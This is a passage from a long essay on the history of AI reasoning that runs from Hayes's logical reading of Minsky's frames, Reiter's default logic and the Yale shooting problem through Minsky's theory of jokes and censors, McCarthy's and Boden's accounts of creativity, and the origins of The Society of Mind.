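### Hayes translates a frame

Patrick Hayes, a British researcher who had developed much of the logical approach with John McCarthy, replied to the enthusiasm for frames in *The Logic of Frames* (1979). He asked what a frame means, however a program stores it. According to *Frame-Based Systems*, a short survey of the field, programmers had until then defined a frame's meaning only by what their programs did. Hayes concluded that most of the frame idea is a new way of writing parts of first-order logic.

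When Minsky's birthday party frame is translated into logic, the frame becomes a property that a thing can have, and each terminal becomes a relation between that thing and whatever fills the terminal.

| In the frame | In logic |
|---|---|
| A birthday party | Party(x) |
| A terminal for the host, which always has some value | If Party(x), then there is a y such that Host(x, y) |
| A marker: the host must be a person | If Party(x) and Host(x, y), then Person(y) |
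| A larger frame, "social event", that includes parties | If Party(x), then SocialEvent(x) |
| Jack's party, with the host terminal filled | Party(p) and Host(p, Jack) |

It now follows by ordinary deduction that Jack is a person and that p is a social event. A frame program reaches the same conclusions by checking a marker and looking in the larger frame. Logic can express shared terminals just as easily by using the same name in two statements. For example, Right(view 1, B) and Left(view 2, B) both refer to face B of Minsky's cube.

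The translation also exposes an ambiguity in the frame notation, which doesn't show whether a frame describes birthday parties or gives the conditions for recognising one. A program can use the statements in the table to infer what is true of a party once it knows there is one. To recognise a party, it needs the reverse rule, that any event with a host, presents and a cake is a birthday party. That rule is false, because a colleague's farewell can have all three.

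Defaults were the part of frames that did not fit into first-order logic. The party-frame has cake as its default food, but a party with only ice cream would contradict an axiom that every party has cake. Hayes read the default as a statement about the program's own knowledge, roughly that if nothing it knows determines what the food is, the food is cake. To use such a statement, a program has to reason about what it does and doesn't know. Hayes accepted this as a real addition to what first-order logic usually offers.

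Hayes had a strong case about what frames can express, and description logics, a family of restricted logics for defining classes, later grew out of the same reading of frames. But his argument does not answer Minsky's point about how knowledge is used. A telephone directory in random order contains the same statements as one in alphabetical order, but finding a number in it would take far too long. Hayes treated the grouping of facts into frames as a matter of how to build the program, while Minsky treated it as most of the theory, since a thinker who retrieves the party-frame gets the relevant facts together and can ignore the rest.

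### Snarks and Boojums

The logician Raymond Reiter, of the University of British Columbia, worked out a logic for defaults. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, a report that became a journal article in 1980, treated default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. His theories have two parts, a set W of ordinary facts and a set D of default rules. Each rule has the form

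α : M β / γ

and means that anyone who believes α, and whose other beliefs do not rule out β, should also believe γ. The M stands for "it is consistent to assume". In the most common rules, which Reiter called normal, β and γ are the same. The rule about cake is Party(x) : M Food(x, cake) / Food(x, cake).

Whether a rule applies depends on what the reasoner does not believe, and that depends on which other rules have applied. Reiter dealt with this circularity by defining an extension, a complete set of beliefs that a reasoner could hold given the facts and the rules. The test for whether a set E is an extension starts with the facts, W. It repeatedly adds whatever follows by deduction, along with the conclusion of every rule whose α is already included and whose β does not conflict with E. If the result is exactly E when nothing more can be added, E is an extension.

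Minsky gives a good test case in *Nonverbal Reasoning*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986). A child hears that most Snarks are green and that every Boojum is a Snark, and concludes that most Boojums are green. As with the jockeys' weight, she has substituted a typical case for the actual one instead of using logic. Her conclusion is wrong because Boojums are albino Snarks.

In default logic, "most Snarks are green" becomes the rule Snark(x) : M Green(x) / Green(x). Suppose every Boojum is a Snark and b is a Boojum. Then b is a Snark, and since nothing conflicts with Green(b), the rule applies and the only extension contains Green(b). Now add the facts that all Boojums are albino and that no albino is green. It follows that b is not green, so the rule no longer applies to b and the only extension no longer contains Green(b). The rule still applies to a Snark about which nothing special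 is known. The new facts have removed an old conclusion, which Minsky said no logistic system could do, so the logicians had a full answer to his objection about monotonicity.

Reiter's logic does not reproduce the child's reasoning exactly, because its rules give conclusions only about particular creatures, while her conclusion was about Boojums in general. A default in his system is a rule for reasoning, not a statement, so a reasoner can't derive a new default from old ones.

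The example gets harder if Boojums are only typically albino, which adds the rule Boojum(x) : M not-Green(x) / not-Green(x). Either rule can apply to b, and applying one blocks the other, so the theory has two extensions, one in which b is green and one in which it isn't. People choose the second without hesitation because the rule about Boojums is more specific, but Reiter's definition ignores specificity. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, found that rules that look harmless individually can lead to wrong conclusions together, and that the remedy is to rewrite them. The new Snark rule would make x green only if it is consistent to assume that x is green *and not a Boojum*. This works, but whoever writes the Snark rule now has to know about Boojums, and has to change the rule again for each new exception.

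Other researchers ranked the rules instead. *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (2011) gives the example of a priest who is also a man. The defaults conflict over whether he drinks vodka, and giving one priority over the other resolves the conflict. *Frame-Based Systems* describes work that derives the ranking from the network of classes, so nobody has to write it by hand. McCarthy's alternative to default logic was circumscription, which adds an axiom that limits exceptions to those the facts require. Brewka, in *The Logic of Inheritance in Frame Systems*, translated frames with exceptions into first-order formulas and used circumscription to let a smaller class override a larger one. This completed the part of the translation that Hayes had set aside.

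Sometimes neither rule is more specific than the other. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, used a well-known case in which Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. In one extension he is a pacifist and in the other he is not. Reiter thought that a reasoner picks one extension and works within it until new information forces a change, much as Minsky's hotel guest keeps a frame until it fails. Hanks and McDermott objected that no procedure isolates a single extension, and they accepted only conclusions that hold in every extension. This yields only that Nixon either is or is not a pacifist, which they thought reasonable.

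Default logic thus answers only part of Minsky's argument about consistency. Conflicting defaults cause no contradiction, because their conclusions end up in separate extensions, each of them consistent. But conflicting facts are still a problem, because if W, the set of facts, contains a contradiction, the only extension contains every statement.

### What defaults cost

Before a program can conclude that b is green, it must show that the opposite cannot be proved from what it believes. No procedure can always do this in first-order logic. In propositional logic, where basic statements have no inner parts, it is possible but slow. According to *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010), the number of extensions can grow exponentially with the number of defaults. Ten people in Nixon's position give 1,024 extensions. A theory can also have no extension at all, for instance if its only rule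 is to believe a statement is false whenever it is consistent to assume it is true.

Stillman (1992), in *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics*, and Georg Gottlob, working independently in the same year, determined exactly how hard reasoning in propositional default logic is. Deciding whether a conclusion holds in every extension belongs to a class of problems presumably harder than checking an ordinary propositional argument, and Stillman showed that this is true even when every default is normal.

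Default logic therefore defeats the purpose of a default, which is to save work. The hotel guest assumes there is a ceiling so that she doesn't have to look. A program that follows Reiter's definition does more work to assume the ceiling than to deduce it, because it must also search for objections. It could stop searching after a limited time, as a PLANNER program did, but then it might miss an objection. The logicians' answer therefore strengthened Minsky's complaint about combinatorial growth.

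### The gun that unloaded itself

Logicians had hoped that defaults would solve the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969 and which is unrelated to Minsky's frames. If John wakes up and then eats breakfast, we cannot prove in first-order logic that he is still awake without an axiom stating that eating breakfast leaves people awake. Most events leave most facts unchanged, so with a hundred facts and a hundred kinds of event, a programmer would need nearly ten thousand such axioms. The obvious remedy is a default rule that a fact stays true through an event unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact. The reasoner then assumes as few abnormalities as possible.

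Hanks and McDermott, both at Yale University, tried this on a short story now known as the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive at the start. Someone then loads a gun, waits, and shoots at them. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, and a shot from a loaded gun kills the person and so is abnormal with respect to staying alive. No axiom makes waiting abnormal. Any reader expects the person to die, but the logic permits two accounts of what happens.

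| | Intended account | Unwanted account |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The one abnormality | The shot ends being alive | The wait ends being loaded |

Each account has one abnormality, and an account with none is impossible, so assuming as few abnormalities as possible doesn't decide between them. The two accounts agree only that the person ends up alive or dead. A reasoner reaches the unwanted account by working backwards. If nothing abnormal happened at the shot, the person survived, so the gun was not loaded and must have become unloaded during the wait. Unlike Nixon's case, which needed two contradictory rules, this one needs only a single rule that conflicts with itself when applied at different times. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in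 Reiter's logic, in circumscription and in a third logic that McDermott had helped to create.

Within months, Yoav Shoham proposed preferring accounts in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, and Vladimir Lifschitz changed circumscription so that its user can state such a preference. In both, the victim dies. Hanks and McDermott were not reassured, because the conclusion now came from the preference for late changes, and the logic was only used to express it. Other problems would need other preferences. They noted that even this one can mislead, since if several years pass before the shot, it is reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded.

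Reiter later used a simpler method that gives each fact one axiom, which lists everything that can make the fact true or false. The gun is loaded after an event if the event was loading it, or if it was loaded before and the event was not unloading it. Waiting is not on the list, so the gun stays loaded. A hundred facts now need a hundred axioms instead of ten thousand. This works well wherever somebody can list all the ways each fact can change. For a real gun, the list would have to include a cautious friend unloading it and a thief stealing the bullets, and it's hard to see where it would end.

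### McDermott gives up

McDermott had been one of the logicians, but in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987) he argued against the project he had shared with Hayes and McCarthy, which was to write down in logic what people know before deciding how a program will use it. The project makes sense only if a good deal of thinking is deduction, and he no longer believed that. For example, someone who sees an empty soda cup and works out how it got there is guessing at a cause rather than deducing it. He considered the possible defences of the project, including non-monotonic logic, and found none good enough.

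McCarthy disagreed in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), which he wrote in response to a draft. He pointed out that his group alone had already produced two formalisms that solved the shooting problem. He called logic "the only game in town" and bet that anyone who devised another general notation for common sense would end up reintroducing most of it. He also conceded that nobody had yet managed to write down what people know apart from how they use it, and that even toy worlds posed serious unsolved problems.

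Jon Doyle, McDermott's partner in creating that third logic, came closest to Minsky's complaint about relevance. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) observed that most of the conclusions a person could validly draw are useless. Axioms alone can't show which are worth drawing, because that depends on what the reasoner wants, as Minsky had also held. Two agents with the same beliefs might be intelligent or stupid, depending on their motives. Doyle proposed treating a default as a preference for making a certain assumption, and describing preferences and plans as formally as beliefs. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott's criticism of logic too mild and compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus but doesn't want to believe it.

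Nearness is a fair test of what the new logics had achieved. Suppose transitivity is a default, so that if A is near B and B is near C, one believes that A is near C whenever that is consistent. Suppose also that house 1 is not near house 500. In the only extension, every other pair of houses is near, so house 1 is near house 499 but not near house 500 next door. The added fact blocks the default only for the pair it mentions. Minsky wanted the reasoning to stop after a few steps because only a few steps are usually safe. That is knowledge about reasoning, and a default about houses can't express it. McCarthy's notes mention that metatheories, logical theories about other theories, would be important later. A metatheory might hold such knowledge, but a program would still have to decide when to consult it.

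### Where the axioms come from

Minsky doubted that anyone could represent ordinary knowledge as a large number of small, independently true statements. Results from large language models, which learn from text, have since given this view some support. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) reports that these models have done much better than logical formalisations on tests of common sense, and that common sense has proved easier to learn from data than to write down in logic. This counts equally against frames that a programmer fills in by hand.

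Some logicians now accept much of Minsky's criticism of deduction. Kakas (2025), in *Aristotle's Original Idea*, argues that the absolute certainty of proof, which suits mathematics and theoretical science, is the wrong standard for artificial intelligence. He proposes to build on Aristotle's account of debate, in which a better argument can overturn a conclusion. Certainty remains the right standard for proofs that a computer checks line by line.

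A language model that has learned common sense does not necessarily handle defaults as the logicians think it should. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of inference, with 20 or so examples of each. The patterns included the Nixon case and the penguin that doesn't fly although birds do, which has the same form as the albino Boojum example. Several of the best models did well, but most either failed to separate default conclusions from strict deductions or treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly". Models that had scored above 75% lost about 11% in accuracy on average when they were made to reason step by step before answering. Newer models may do better.

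The scoring in that study follows expert opinion, and people don't always agree with the experts. In one pattern, the premises are that dogs are hairy, dogs have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog. The experts conclude that Fido is hairy, since his legs have no bearing on his coat. Kirkpatrick and Sterken report that in earlier experiments, people often resisted a default conclusion about an individual that already broke another default. They may assume that a dog that is odd in one way is likely to be odd in others, which is not a foolish assumption. If so, default logic works better as a design for a program than as a description of human thought.

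Language models have also had difficulty reasoning about change. *ProRAC* (2025), which describes a method for helping them track actions, traces their typical errors to old problems in the logic of action. Models failed to account for what an action leaves unchanged, its indirect effects, or one of its preconditions.

In the newest approach, a language model writes the axioms and a separate logic program works out the conclusions. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had models translate problems from ordinary language into answer set programming, a non-monotonic language that can express defaults and exceptions directly. The model revises its rules when something goes wrong. On tasks that involve exceptions, this did much better than translation into monotonic logic. Across six sets of test problems, the repeated correction contributed most to the results, and it largely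 replaced the background knowledge that experts would otherwise have written by hand. Minsky had said in 1974 that thinking begins with defective networks and slowly refines them, and he thought logicians had missed this because they were obsessed with consistency. This method also normally starts with a defective set of axioms. But each test problem comes with a definite question, so the model doesn't have to decide which questions are worth asking, as the robot at the roadside does.

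## Jokes, analogy and creativity in Minsky's essays

If people think by swapping one frame for another, and no rule of logic guarantees the result, they should make many mistakes, and Minsky agreed that they do. In *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious*, Minsky (1980) used a theory of humour to try to explain how people keep most of these mistakes under control, and how the same unreliable process sometimes gives them a good new idea.

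Minsky started from Sigmund Freud, who supposed in his 1905 book on jokes that the mind has censors, unconscious barriers that make forbidden thoughts hard to think. In Freud's account, a joke hides a sexual or aggressive thought behind an innocent meaning, the simple-minded censors let it through, and the listener laughs with relief. This doesn't explain why nonsense is funny. Freud himself puzzled over the "knife without a blade which has no handle", which offends nobody. Minsky proposed that people also learn to forbid bad reasoning. A child who thinks herself into a contradiction or an endless loop finds it unpleasant, and she can tell without a parent's help that something has gone wrong.

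### The cake and the liqueur

The essay opens with one of Freud's jokes. A gentleman orders a cake in a pastry shop, brings it back, and asks for a glass of liqueur instead. He drinks the liqueur and starts to leave without paying. When the owner stops him, he replies that he gave the cake in exchange for the drink. The owner objects that he didn't pay for the cake either, and the gentleman answers that he hadn't eaten it.

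Everything the gentleman does or says fits a familiar frame.

| The gentleman's move | Frame | What the frame permits |
|---|---|---|
| He brings back the cake and asks for a liqueur | Changing an order | Giving up one item and taking another |
| He says he gave the cake for the liqueur | Trade | Owing nothing after handing over something of equal value |
| He says he hadn't eaten the cake | Returned goods | Paying nothing for what one has given back |

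These frames share terminals for the customer, the cake and the debt, so the listener carries their contents from one line to the next. According to Minsky, each pair of neighbouring sentences matches a step that usually works, but somewhere in the chain an assignment changes improperly. Perhaps the payment moves from the cake to the drink, or "owns" turns into "possesses". Minsky left each listener to form a theory of the mistake.

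If we count the debts, both of Minsky's guesses lead to the same step. Suppose the cake and the liqueur cost one coin each. The gentleman owes one coin when he takes the cake, nothing when he returns it, and one coin again when he takes the liqueur. His defence uses the returned cake twice, first to cancel its own price and then to pay for the drink. In frame terms, he has put the cake in the payment terminal of the trade-frame. That terminal needs a marker requiring the customer to own whatever he pays with, and he had the cake without owning it. The listener may feel that something is wrong before she can identify it, because she has safely used each of these steps many times.

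### A sudden change of frame

In another joke from the essay, two villagers spend a day hunting birds with guns and a dog, and catch nothing. One says they must be doing something wrong, and the other suggests they aren't throwing the dog high enough. Until that last remark, the dog has filled the terminal for the animal that fetches the birds. The remark moves it to a terminal for something the hunters throw at the birds, and the listener has to picture the whole day again. Minsky thought the element most common to all kinds of humour was a word or phrase that suddenly makes the listener see everything in the scene from a different viewpoint.

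An insight involves the same change of frame as a joke. Someone who learns to think of electricity as water in pipes still pictures the same battery, wires and lamp, but sees each as part of a plumbing system. She can then apply what she knows about pipes, such as that a narrow one lets less through. The dog in the joke also takes on a new role, but nothing that follows from it is useful to a hunter. A joke and an insight therefore differ in whether the conclusions from the new frame hold up, which a person usually can't tell until she has made the shift.

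Shifts also differ in how much effort they take. A person switches from thinking of one kind of kitchen chair to another without noticing, but is slightly surprised if a park bench turns out to be an armchair. Comparing football with chess takes a little effort, and comparing it with solitaire takes more. A joke can fail because its shift is too great. Freud told one about a man at dinner who runs mayonnaise through his hair, then apologises, saying he thought it was spinach. One of Minsky's readers had heard it with broccoli instead of mayonnaise. Minsky found this version funnier because a person could mistake broccoli for spinach, which puts a plausible mistake in an absurd setting. He suspected that Freud had misremembered the joke.

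### Two ways to find an analogy

Minsky distinguished particular and general methods for finding frames worth shifting to. The particular method uses the difference pointers of the 1974 memo, each of which he later described as a fragment of an analogy, "A's are like B's, except for D". If a pointer proves misleading, a person can refine it or add another. Such mistakes do little harm, because each correction affects only the frames involved.

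If nothing in a new situation brings a particular frame to mind, a person can use a general method, such as comparing the situation with a large class of frames and choosing the one that fits best. This does much better than chance, but sometimes the best fit does more harm than good. Minsky argued that the person should not alter the method when this happens, because almost any change that prevents this one error will make the method worse at everything else. A child who wants his sister's toy begins with the most general way of getting things, which is to take them, and his parents stop him. If he concluded that he must never take what he wants, he would be helpless. He has to keep the general method and remember the particular case where he shouldn't use it.

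Minsky concluded from this that "positive general principles need always to be supplemented by negative, anecdotal censors". His argument is good against making a single large correction to a method that already works well, but weaker against making many small ones. Neural networks, for example, learn from a great many examples by slightly changing settings that all their knowledge shares, and their general ability improves as a result. A child can also generalise his censors. Minsky described how someone who learns not to chain too many judgements of nearness may come to distrust any kind of inference that he has used too many times in a row.

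### Censors, suppressors and the B-brain

A mind can stop a thought after it has begun or prevent it from starting. Minsky called both mechanisms censors in 1980. In the *Glossary and Bibliography* of *The Society of Mind*, he called only the preventive kind censors and the other kind suppressors.

A suppressor is easy to make because it only has to recognise a bad thought and interrupt it, but the thought still occurs every time. A censor prevents the thought by recognising its precursors, the states of mind that usually lead to it. This takes a short-term memory of what has just happened and a long-term memory that may grow very large, since one bad thought can have many precursors. The advantage is that a precursor usually leads to several possible next steps, and blocking one leaves the others open. For example, a suppressor stops a boy from grabbing his sister's toy as his hand closes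 on it, while a censor acts earlier, when he sees her playing with it, so he thinks of asking her or offering a swap instead.

For this to work, something must watch the thinking, and Minsky proposed a simple model of this. An A-brain receives signals from the world and acts on the world. A B-brain receives signals from inside the A-brain and acts on the A-brain, without needing to understand what the A-brain is thinking about. Suppose someone tells a child "I am telling a lie". She reasons that if this is false, he isn't lying, so it must be true, so he is lying, and so on. Her B-brain has no theory of truth, but it can detect that the same state keeps returning and break the loop.

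The B-brain would have more trouble with the cake joke. It can detect loops, aimless wandering and confusion from the pattern of thinking, whatever the subject, but the gentleman's argument is short and each step is routine, so nothing in the pattern looks wrong. To catch the mistake, a B-brain would have to know that people can't pay with things they don't own, or else learn from the bad result and store a record of what came before it. Minsky explained how such records could be useful but not how a mind decides which of the preceding states caused the bad result.

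In Minsky's theory, laughter helps censors learn by keeping the absurd thought in attention. It also interrupts the line of thought so thoroughly that the person can't act on it. *Humor and Censorship*, from the 1986 book, adds that temporary memory has to stay frozen while the censors learn, because it holds the record of what led up to the mistake. Minsky suspected that scolding tends to produce suppressors and laughing tends to produce censors. He thought people might accumulate millions of them.

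Part of this became a program, which Winston described in *Learning by Augmenting Rules and Accumulating Censors*, a memo written by 1983. The program learns if-then rules from precedents and exercises and adds "unless" conditions to them. One rule might be that a bird can fly unless it is an ostrich. Another rule, that a bird taller than a man is an ostrich, would then act as a censor on the first. The program blocks a rule only when the facts it already has directly show that an "unless" condition is true. It can therefore miss an objection, but it avoids the open-ended search for objections that made Reiter's default logic require so much computation. Its censors block particular conclusions, such as that a bird can fly, but they don't watch for confused thinking, as a B-brain would.

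### The evidence from humour

Minsky acknowledged that censors are hard to observe, because a good one would act so quickly and gently that the person notices nothing. In his glossary, he wrote that experimental psychologists had virtually ignored the idea, presumably because it is difficult to study what people do not think.

Minsky relied mainly on everyday observations. He thought jokes are less funny the second time because the first hearing creates a new censor. But a listener who remembers a joke already knows the second frame, and the loss of surprise would explain the fading without any censors. Sexual jokes, however, stay funny for many people. Minsky suggested that the censors for sex learn slowly, and *Good Humor*, another section of the 1986 book, connects this with the slow changes in infatuation and grief. The suggestion protects the theory, but nobody can check it without a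 separate way to measure how fast a censor learns. Otherwise, whether a joke fades or lasts, he could explain it by assuming a learning speed that fits.

In his notes to the 1980 essay, Minsky raised a more serious difficulty. Adults in good company joke as much to develop analogies as to rule them out, and here, he wrote, "my distinction between positive and negative seems to fall apart". He replied that a theory of how humour begins in children can survive a counterexample from adults, who have rebuilt their minds many times. He may be right, but this defence leaves fewer cases that could count against the theory. Another difficulty is that babies laugh when tickled, long before they can follow a faulty argument.

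The idea of a frame-shift has better support, since it agrees with a long-standing view among psychologists that a joke sets up one interpretation and abruptly replaces it with another. That view doesn't need censors. To support censors, an experiment would have to show that laughter teaches people what to avoid. One could tell the cake joke to half a class, give the other half a sober explanation of the same fallacy, and see which group later falls for similar swindles more often. Minsky cited no experiment of this kind. He thought it more useful at that stage to try out pieces of theory on computers than on people, and by that standard Winston's program is his best evidence. It shows that a machine can learn and use something like censors, but it doesn't establish whether people do.

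### Creativity from ordinary abilities

Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, applied the same approach to creativity, which the glossary later listed as a myth. He argued that people should explain how ordinary composers write ordinary symphonies before trying to explain Beethoven. In his view, a work looks more creative the less its critic understands the mind that produced it. People are struck by ideas they did not have themselves, but they take their own for granted and rarely ask where those came from.

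Minsky thought a genius has an unusual combination of abilities, none of them very special: an intense concern with some subject, great proficiency in it, enough confidence to withstand the scorn of peers, and common sense. Proficiency alone is just craftsmanship, and confidence alone is stubbornness. The combination could be very rare. If one person in fifty had the concern, one in fifty the proficiency and one in fifty the confidence, and these were independent, only one in 125,000 would have all three.

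Minsky then asked why some people acquire so many skills, and suggested that they have found better ways to learn. Most children who fill a pail with sand think about the pail. By accident, one child might become interested in how her pail-filling improves, and so get slightly better at learning. Each improvement would help her make the next, so the small initial difference could become enormous. In the original version of the essay, Minsky noted that a parent could hardly notice and reward this. The child would seem to be doing less than before, and someone might tell her to snap out of it.

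He offered no study of creative people's childhoods to support this hypothesis, and it fits awkwardly with his glossary, where he wrote that even the most outstanding prodigies rarely develop twice as quickly as other children. Someone whose learning kept accelerating should keep pulling further ahead. He could reply that the gap opens later, when other people stop improving how they learn, but the hypothesis would still be a guess.

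Minsky thought the interesting problem was how people build controls that "appropriately exploit and suppress" originality, which he did not consider the hard part. He also denied that chance is the source of creativity, because a machine can easily produce random behaviour, and randomness doesn't explain why creative people's work is so consistent.

### The checkerboard with two corners missing

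In 1976 John McCarthy told Minsky that there is a worthwhile concept of creativity, that it is not a myth, and that it covers more than whatever nobody has programmed yet. For McCarthy, being creative means bringing into a mental situation a new element that cannot be constructed in certain standard ways from what the thinker has already considered. Because creativity is relative to what the thinker has already considered, the same idea can be creative for a beginner and routine for an expert. McCarthy wanted researchers to study such "easy creativity".

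His favourite example is a puzzle about a checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares, if each domino covers two adjacent squares? Trying every arrangement would take very long, but the colours of the squares give the answer quickly. Adjacent squares differ in colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 black squares and 31 white ones. The two missing corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes cannot cover it.

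McCarthy considered the proof creative because colour plays no part in the rules of the puzzle. *Creative Solutions to Problems* (McCarthy, 1999) gave a sharper definition, under which a solution is creative if it uses concepts that are absent from the statement of the problem and the general knowledge around it. The definition applies to solutions and leaves open how people find them. It also separates creativity from difficulty, although the two often go together. A checkerboard does have colours, but McCarthy argued that people at first dismiss them as irrelevant, just as it is irrelevant whether the board is black and white or green and off-white.

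The puzzle led to an informal competition for the least creative proof. Minsky's entry goes diagonal by diagonal, starting from a missing corner. The diagonal next to that corner has two squares, which touch only the missing corner and the next diagonal, so two dominoes must extend into that next diagonal. They cover two of its three squares, so one domino must extend from the third square into the following diagonal, and so on.

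| Squares in the diagonal | Covered from the previous diagonal | Dominoes extending to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |

Three dominoes therefore reach the middle diagonal of eight squares, and by the same count three more reach it from the opposite corner. Two of the diagonal's squares stay bare, and no other dominoes can reach them. McCarthy gave this proof high marks for lack of creativity because it works only for a board of this size. But he concluded that it was creative after all, as were the other human entries, since counting dominoes between diagonals is also a new element. It is also close to the colour proof, because the squares of each diagonal all have one colour and neighbouring diagonals have opposite colours.

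McCarthy accepted only computer proofs as non-creative. Mark Stickel's program produced one using 256 yes-or-no variables, one for each square and direction in which a domino might extend. The program searched until it had ruled out every possibility, which took 5.3 seconds on a computer of the late 1990s. According to *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021), any proof of the puzzle by resolution, a rule that combines two either-or statements into a third, must grow exponentially with the size of the board. Extended resolution can avoid this problem because it also allows a proof to define new variables that were not in the problem. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) describes extended resolution proofs that use arithmetic on remainders after division by three and work for boards more than 1,000 squares on each side. This is an exact counterpart to McCarthy's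 idea, since new terms turn an impractically long proof into a manageable one. But the method depends on a counting strategy that people chose for this kind of problem, so these proofs show the value of a new element but not how a program could find it.

Minsky and McCarthy were partly talking about different things. Minsky denied that new ideas need a special process, while McCarthy was describing what a new solution contains. An ordinary process might find a solution with a new element in it. The puzzle is still a hard test for Minsky's process. The solver's checkerboard-frame already includes the two colours, but experience has taught her that colour doesn't matter when she fits shapes together. In Minsky's terms, this lesson is a sensible censor, but here it hides the answer.

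Failure can help her here, much as Minsky thought. If she places 30 dominoes, the two squares left over always match in colour, because the dominoes have covered 30 squares of each colour. She has the key idea once she describes her failures as "two squares left, both black". But she could just as easily describe them by where the squares are, or by how many dominoes she placed. Minsky's theory allows her to store and reuse a description of what went wrong, but the creative step here is choosing that description.

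### Combining, exploring and transforming

The philosopher Margaret Boden agreed with Minsky that creativity belongs to ordinary intelligence and with McCarthy that it is real. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she thought a theory need only explain ideas that are new to whoever has them, since any idea that is new in history is also new to the person who has it. She described three ways people come up with such ideas.

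People *combine* familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. They *explore* a "conceptual space", an established style of thinking whose rules are often unstated, such as a kind of music or a theory of molecules. They *transform* such a space by changing or dropping one of its rules, which allows ideas that nobody could have had before. Boden's example of transformation is benzene. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules are open strings of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring, and this opened up a branch of chemistry.

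Frames fit this scheme quite well. Linking two frames is combination, and trying new fillers in the terminals of one frame is exploration. Kekulé's step was transformation, because he changed a marker, the condition that a molecule must be an open string. Minsky's theory explains much more about combination and exploration than about transformation. When a molecule does not fit the frame, a chemist can make an excuse, look for another frame or revise the frame itself, but Minsky gave no rule for when to give up a marker that has always worked. Boden admitted that the boundary of transformation is vague, because any change to a rule permits something new, and someone has to judge whether the change is fundamental.

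Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three for computers, although it is the easiest for people. A program can keep producing new combinations, but few will be worth having. When Macbeth says that sleep "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care", the reader has to know that knitting can mend a sleeve as well as make one. Programs in 2009 lacked this broad range of associations, which language models have since acquired from text. Boden's best example was JAPE, a program that makes riddles such as "What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive." It had templates for nine types of joke and a network of more than 30,000 items with information on meaning, spelling and sound. Its programmers also had to write rules for which words were suitable in each template. JAPE avoided most bad combinations because people had excluded them in advance, whereas Minsky's censors would learn to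 exclude them from experience.

Two picture-making programs support his view that control is the harder problem, since the one with more scope for originality was less useful to an artist. Karl Sims and William Latham each wrote a program that makes random changes to image-generating programs, while a person picks the results worth developing. Sims allowed drastic changes, such as putting one whole program inside another. His images could be completely unlike their predecessors, but the program couldn't keep to a style, and people who tried to steer it towards certain shapes or colours were soon disappointed. Latham allowed only small changes, mostly to numbers. He said he could never have imagined the resulting images, but they were still recognisably in his own style.

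Boden's account of BACON, a family of programs that rediscovered laws of physics, counts against Minsky's claim that good problems are usually easier to think of than to solve. Minsky's reason was that anyone who solves a hard problem must invent smaller ones along the way. BACON found Ohm's law and one of Kepler's laws of planetary motion in old experimental data, but its programmers had told it to look for mathematical relationships, beginning with the simplest. Boden thought the greater achievement of early physicists was to ask whether mathematics describes nature at all. That question was not part of any larger problem they had been trying to solve.

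### Rare ideas and the culture that keeps them

In the jokes essay, Minsky set aside the subtlest, once-in-a-lifetime analogies, arguing that we "hardly need a general theory" of them. He compared them to favourable mutations in evolution, since few occur to any one person and culture then passes them on to everybody else.

The spread of ideas through a culture explains why ordinary people can think of gases as particles, which most of them would never have discovered. It also means that an idea can become common even if very few people are able to come up with it. If an analogy occurred to one person in ten million, about a hundred people in a population of a billion would think of it, and only one of them would need to write it down. But a theory of new ideas ought to explain why the chance is one in ten million and not zero, and cultural spread can't explain that. The comparison with evolution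 doesn't remove the problem, because biologists can explain how mutations arise, through errors in copying genes.

Minsky could complete the comparison by saying that a great insight is a lucky frame-shift, produced in the same way as a joke, which other people test and keep. This would explain great ideas without a special faculty, but it would also make them a matter of luck, and some people have them too often for that. Boden's example is Alan Turing, who did revolutionary work in mathematics, computer science, cryptography and theoretical biology. Minsky had refused to explain creativity by chance because creative people are so consistent. To explain someone like Turing, Minsky's theory has to fall back on learning to learn. He described a child with a pail of sand to illustrate this, but gave no procedure that a programmer could write down.

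## The Society of Mind: a fuller theory that few have tried to build

Minsky's fullest attempt to supply procedures of this kind is *The Society of Mind* (1986). In it he tried to build frames, and the rest of the mind, out of agents, processes so simple that none is intelligent on its own.

Push Singh, a doctoral student who worked with Minsky, traced the theory in *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) to a robot that Minsky, Papert and their students built in the late 1960s. The robot looked at a structure of children's blocks through cameras and built a copy with a mechanical hand. Singh thought the project had shown them how complicated ordinary abilities are. They needed hundreds of small programs, with names such as Move, See and Grasp, and no single method worked well alone. For example, the robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, so it also had to use knowledge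 about which objects were likely to be there. In 1962 the AI researcher Allen Newell had written that a problem solver should be "a single personality" that carries one context wherever it goes. Minsky and Papert came to think that everyday seeing and grasping would overwhelm such a solver.

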